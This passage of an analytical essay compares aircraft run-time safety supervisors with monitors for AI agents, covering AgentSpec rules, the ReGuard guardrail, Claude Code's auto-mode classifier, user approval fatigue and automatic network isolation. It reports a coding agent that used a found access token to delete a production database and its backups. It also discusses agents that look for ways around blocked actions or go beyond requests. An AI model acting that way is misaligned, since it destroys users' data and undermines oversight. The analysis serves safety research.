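Aircraft experiments are fewer and have more safeguards. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to fly a simulated X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 later used for Guardrails. The network flew the aircraft toward another, and the supervisor had to steer it away. The researchers designed the supervisor using a simple model of flight, then tested it on a more detailed one built from flight data, with delays in the controls. This addresses the model condition directly, but only for one simulated aircraft.

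*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly as wingman to another aircraft. It names the X-62A as one suitable aircraft. The team would plan every scenario and simulate it before the flight. Run time assurance would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot on board would be ready to take control if it failed.

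Putting a human behind the software reverses the order in Auto GCAS, where the software is the last resort. Because the human is slower, the software must act before its own last moment. Suppose the aircraft must stay 30 m apart and are closing at 10 m/s. The gap shrinks by 5 m if the software takes half a second to respond, and by 25 m if a pilot takes 2.5 seconds. To leave the pilot time to respond, the software must act before the gap falls to 55 m, and earlier still to allow for the manoeuvre itself. A test with a backup pilot can therefore show that a supervisor works, but not that it works when it acts as late as it would in service.

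AI programs have since flown the X-62A in close combat manoeuvres. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in 2024 that they had flown it against a crewed F-16 the year before, and that the X-62A's safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the whole arrangement can be flown safely, but little evidence that the network alone is safe, because counting pilot takeovers leaves out any corrections made by software.

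The Guardrails flights had human pilots, but they are also relevant to AI because the filter has no information about who is flying. A network might still expose weaknesses that a human pilot cannot, for example by changing its commands many times a second in ways the simple flight model does not capture.

Singletary and colleagues list neural-network taxiing among the successes of run time assurance but give no results. Taxiing suits the method because an aircraft on the ground can stop. If the network steers by camera, however, the monitor needs its own measurement of the aircraft's position, because an error in the network's estimate would otherwise affect both.

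### The ASTM standard and certification

Testing alone is not enough to certify a learned flight controller. Civil aviation allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A network would need to fly about three billion hours without such a failure to show statistically that it meets that limit. After every change to the network, it would be unclear whether the testing had to start again.

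ASTM F3269, a standard from an American standards body, offers a way around this for unmanned aircraft. It describes how to keep an aircraft's flight within safe bounds when the aircraft contains "complex functions", such as a neural network, that developers cannot verify by the usual methods. The first edition, published in 2017, follows the switching design, in which a monitor replaces the complex function with a recovery function when the aircraft approaches a boundary. There can be several recovery functions, for example for terrain, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, with a switch that chooses among them. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the second edition opens the way to other kinds of filter, which could include one that makes the smallest correction.

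The standard moves most of the burden of proof from the network to the monitor, the switch and the recoveries. These are conventional software and hardware, and aviation already has guidance for both, such as DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronics. Hobbs and Li call F3269 and its predecessor the first certification recommendations for run time assurance. They consider the method the most likely way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove properties of the networks themselves.

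Even with a recommendation, a developer still needs approval, and must convince the authority that the boundary is right and the recoveries work. The network must also perform well under the supervisor. One that needed intervention every few minutes would be safe in theory but useless for its task, and it would trigger the recovery far more often than a good one. Hobbs and Li add that European work on certifying neural networks has focused on tasks such as recognising images, and that criteria for controllers trained by reinforcement learning still need research.

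## Software agents: which conditions carry over

"Act only when humans no longer can" covers two proposals for software agents. In the first, a *supervised agent* takes the pilot's place and works freely until a simple monitor stops it at the last safe moment. This is run time assurance with an agent as the primary controller. In the second, an *emergency agent* takes the place of Auto GCAS. People make the decisions, and the agent may act without approval only when nobody could answer in time. A supervised agent is safe if its monitor can recognise harm before it happens, while an emergency agent is safe if its judgement is good enough to replace a person's for a short time.

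Auto GCAS meets six conditions that make late intervention workable. The danger has a measurable boundary, the computer can forecast the aircraft's path reliably, and flight tests have proved the one manoeuvre it flies. The system holds the controls for only a few seconds before handing them back, it rarely intervenes unnecessarily, and the pilot it overrides also wants to avoid the crash.

### A deletion with no approach

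On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent used a single command to delete the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for running car rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

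Much of this account comes from PocketOS's founder, but the cloud provider, Railway, has confirmed how the deletion worked. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway's web dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to reverse the same deletion.

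A fighter in the 30° dive loses 125 m of height every second, so a monitor can track the margin as it shrinks. The car approaching the wall has limited acceleration, so its margin can shrink only so much in one step. The database had no such limit, and one command used up its whole margin. The last safe moment was just before that command ran, with no measurable warning beforehand. A monitor could still have blocked the command, but only by judging the command itself.

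That judgement depends partly on what the user wants, whereas an aircraft that hits the ground has crashed whatever the pilot intended. An engineer closing down an old system may issue the same command, and then the deletion is correct.

Railway recovered the data and changed its programming interface so that every deletion can be reversed for 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware also reports. A deletion now leaves time to intervene before the loss is permanent, as the approach of two aircraft does before a collision. The last safe moment comes two days after the command, and the backup manoeuvre is an undo that engineers can test in advance. A person has time to use it, so no automatic system needs emergency authority. The remedy works only if someone notices the loss within 48 hours, and it doesn't help with a leaked password, because the disclosure can't be reversed.

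### Checking each command against rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules that a computer checks before an agent acts. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. For example, a rule for a payment agent might ask the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the user's family. Other rules stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or make the language model reconsider. Checking the conditions takes 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average run of the coding agent takes 25 seconds, so the checks add little delay.

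To test the rules, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent refused many of them but tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. In two categories, 58 programs did not contain the intended fault. The rules flagged 91% of the other 364, which fits the paper's claim of more than 90%. The rules also stopped harmless programs. When the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, they allowed 58 to run, about one in six, although every instruction was meant to be risky.

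The agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files, the category closest to the PocketOS case, so the rules never had to stop a deletion. The PocketOS agent had an ordinary task, so refusing harmful instructions would not have helped.

In a second test, an agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, and with rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about one in 13. Blocking every hazardous instruction is a good result, but the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the hazards in the test. One rule, which blocked pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects, prevented 96 of the hazards.

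Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented five of eight traffic violations in a driving test. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that covered only the system files named in its examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned pouring altogether, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. Writing down the boundary is again the hard part, as Hobbs and colleagues found for autonomous vehicles.

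### Steering to a recovery

Stopping is a poor response for an agent that is driving a car toward an obstacle. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore trained a guardrail, ReGuard, that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. They start from a margin ℓ, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The value of a situation z is then

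V(z) = max over policies of [min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t)]

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, and a policy is a way of choosing actions. V is the smallest margin the agent will have from time t on if it does its best to avoid failure. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable. V expresses the safe set of Auto GCAS in another form, but ReGuard learns it by trial and error in simulation instead of calculating one fixed manoeuvre.

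A purely digital task can have a last safe moment. In one test, a shopping agent had to bring a cart under $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose, with invented prices, that the cart is $30 over budget, two removals remain, and the most expensive items cost $18 and $14. Removing both brings the cart $2 under budget. If the agent removes a $3 item instead, the cart gets closer to the budget, but the last safe moment has passed, because even removing the $18 item next would leave the cart $9 over.

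ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the same small language model without the training succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training. Eight carts are too few to rank the models.

In the larger driving test, a language model read a description of the road and chose whether to steer left, right or straight on. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for the best untrained model, GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting. Newer models may do better. ReGuard still failed in 18.8% of runs, far too often for a proven backup manoeuvre. It was also overconfident, recognising as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery could not keep the car safe.

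Pandya and colleagues also tried a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure. Combining it with a recovery policy that drove well on its own barely raised the success rate, because the monitor triggered too late for steering to help. It needed to intervene before the vehicle left the safe set (the states from which failure can still be avoided), not just before it left the constraint set (the states that are not yet failures).

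In another experiment, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, much as TCAS instructs a pilot. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a second driver, who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so the experiment tested only how well it could persuade the driver. It intervened in 62% of time steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. Some of these interventions were necessary because the simulated drivers were poor, but no pilot would tolerate a system that intervened so often.

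The method needs a simulator that reliably detects when an action has caused harm. Engineers can build one for a road or a shopping cart, but a company's computer network, with the people and businesses that depend on it, is much harder to simulate.

### False stops for each true one

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor stops mostly harmless ones. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and that a monitor catches every harmful action but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million actions, it makes 100 true stops and 9,999 false ones, or about 100 false stops for each true one. In general,

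false stops per true stop = f(1 − p) / (d × p)

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, f the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, and d the share of harmful actions that it catches.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured values for f and d. In auto mode, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, takes obviously safe actions without review, and a second language model, called the classifier, reviews the rest. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and the classifier then reasons about the flagged actions before deciding. Anthropic measured false stops on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

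| Monitor | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught | False stops per true stop, if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% | 100% | 100 |
| Auto mode, fast filter only | 8.5% | 93.4% | 910 |
| Auto mode, complete | 0.4% | 83% | 48 |

The last column assumes that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. If 1 in 1,000 were harmful, the complete system would make about five false stops for each true one. The true miss rate is also uncertain. With only 52 cases, it could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

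Forty-eight needless fly-ups for every rescue would have ended the Auto GCAS programme. The same rate of false stops may be acceptable for a coding agent, which usually needs only one retry after a false stop. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. A monitor whose interruptions do almost no harm, like the lift doors in Hobbs and colleagues' comparison, can be designed to act early, even if that causes more false alarms.

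In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as destructive but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. This gives it some of the independence of a separate sensor. But the classifier is itself a language model, so engineers cannot verify it as they could a simple monitor. If the monitor and the agent are built on similar models, they may also misread a request in the same way.

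### People who can answer but do not look

An emergency agent is supposed to act only when a person cannot answer, but a person who can answer may do so without checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. The rate alone does not prove carelessness, because if only 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them.

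Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

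The comparison may make the classifier look better than it is, because Anthropic sells the product and the testers were not risking their own code. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety checks had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm, so the difference may have other causes.

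People can still review well when a request is worth their attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, perhaps because a plan gives them something to decide. They also avoid small requests when they can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, the same reaction to nuisances that the designers of Auto GCAS feared.

Auto mode moves the user from what Hobbs and Li call "in the loop", where nothing happens without approval, to "on the loop", where the user watches and can step in. They consider this suitable when people cannot decide quickly enough or need not approve every action. The difference between these two conditions matters for an emergency agent, because if "cannot answer in time" came to include people who are too tired of requests to read them, most of the working day would count as an emergency.

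Handing back control has the same weakness. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval, but people missed most of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Repeated blocks may make users more careful, though the experiment did not test this. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Isolating a computer during an intrusion

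Some emergencies develop faster than people can respond. Microsoft says its Defender security software disconnected a compromised computer from the network without human approval during an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Malicious code runs, and two detection systems raise alerts |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the computer |
| 09:25:16 | Defender starts the isolation |
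| 09:25:28 | The computer is cut off |

The response took 128 seconds, 102 of which Defender spent combining the alerts and choosing an action. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity and no spread to other computers. It argues that waiting for an analyst could have let the attacker steal passwords and gain lasting access. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened during that wait, and the account comes from the vendor. Microsoft's timeline also suggests that the user may have opened the malicious file as early as 08:30, which would have given the attacker far longer than 128 seconds.

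The isolation resembles a fly-up in that it is one fixed action, the same one an analyst would take, and works regardless of how the attacker got in. It expires after a set time, and the security team can end it sooner. These limits avoid the fault of MCAS, which kept reactivating, and settle in advance whose decision prevails, as aviation did for TCAS. Microsoft limits automatic isolation to workstations. An employee may lose some working time if a workstation is isolated by mistake, whereas cutting off a central server could stop a whole company.

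Microsoft says it keeps the threshold for isolation at 99% precision, so about one isolation in 100 is a mistake. If 1 event in 10,000 were a real intrusion, a system that caught every intrusion could reach this precision only if it reacted to at most about one harmless event in a million. Combining several alerts before acting probably helps. The 99% figure does not measure how many intrusions Defender misses.

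Defender acts once its confidence is high enough, instead of waiting for a last safe moment. The attacker chooses when to move, so Defender cannot calculate when the attacker will reach the next computer. Acting on confidence is closer to the way ACAS X times its alerts.

This case also does not support giving emergency authority to a language model that can choose any command. Defender selected an action that its designers had prepared. An agent with wider powers might delete accounts or shut down servers, and each action would need its own tests. An attacker who learned what triggers an isolation might also provoke one to make the company disconnect its own computers.

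### The conditions compared

| Condition | Auto GCAS | Supervised agent | Emergency agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable boundary | Height above mapped ground | Yes for a budget; no for a deletion that may or may not be wanted | Signs of intrusion, but no measured distance to harm |
| Reliable forecast | A few seconds ahead, from a tested model | Weak: ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover | Good diagnosis claimed, but the attacker's next step is unknown |
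| Proven backup manoeuvre | Roll upright and pull up | Blocking or undoing often works; steering to safety is unproven | Yes for isolating a workstation; no for freely chosen actions |
| Brief authority with hand-back | A few seconds, to a pilot who is usually able to fly | One command at a time, but users review poorly | Isolation expires, and staff can end it |
| Few false interventions | Needed, because each is costly | Many, but most are cheap | 99% precision claimed for one action |
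| Supervised party wants to avoid the harm | Yes, unless the pilot misreads the danger | Not assured | The company does; the attacker does not |

The last condition matters more for a supervised agent than the theory of run time assurance suggests. The theory's guarantee covers even a hostile driver, but only if the boundary is exact. A list of rules for a software agent has gaps, and an agent that keeps looking for another way to finish its task may find a gap without any hostile intent. In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which agents went beyond what anyone had asked them to do. After auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer route and not to work around the restriction, but this relies on the agent following the instruction.

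Like a flawed flight-control network, the agent may repeat its mistake when it regains control, because it still has the same goal and the same reason for taking the blocked action. Returning control safely therefore requires changing the task, the agent's permissions or its information, or having a person examine what went wrong.

### How far the analogy goes

The best argument for the analogy is that engineers can create the missing conditions, as they did for Auto GCAS by adding a terrain map. For software agents, they can add a 48-hour undo, a spending limit or isolation that expires. The monitor can also remain separate from the agent. Pandya and colleagues used the same guardrail, without retraining it, on three language models. The alternative to a monitor is often a person who approves nearly everything, so even an imperfect monitor can prevent harm that the person would have missed.

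The analogy fails on timing, however. An aircraft's path becomes easier to predict as the ground gets closer, so by waiting, Auto GCAS predicts more accurately and gives the pilot more time to recover unaided. A supervisor gains nothing by waiting until an agent is about to delete a database, because the command is no clearer a millisecond before it runs and what the user wanted is still in doubt. If the supervisor had asked when the agent first found the access token, it would have had more time and a simpler question to resolve.

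Auto GCAS also guards against only one kind of accident, collision with the ground. Wang and colleagues needed 25 rules for their 25 categories of risky code, and they expect new kinds of risk to need new rules. A good record against the listed dangers would be weak evidence of protection against others, just as the F-16's ground collision record is no evidence of protection against mid-air collisions.

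The objection is strongest for agents that have broad access and can take irreversible actions. It is much weaker for an agent confined to a test system with reliable backups, where a monitor can stop a command early and a person can undo whatever the monitor misses.
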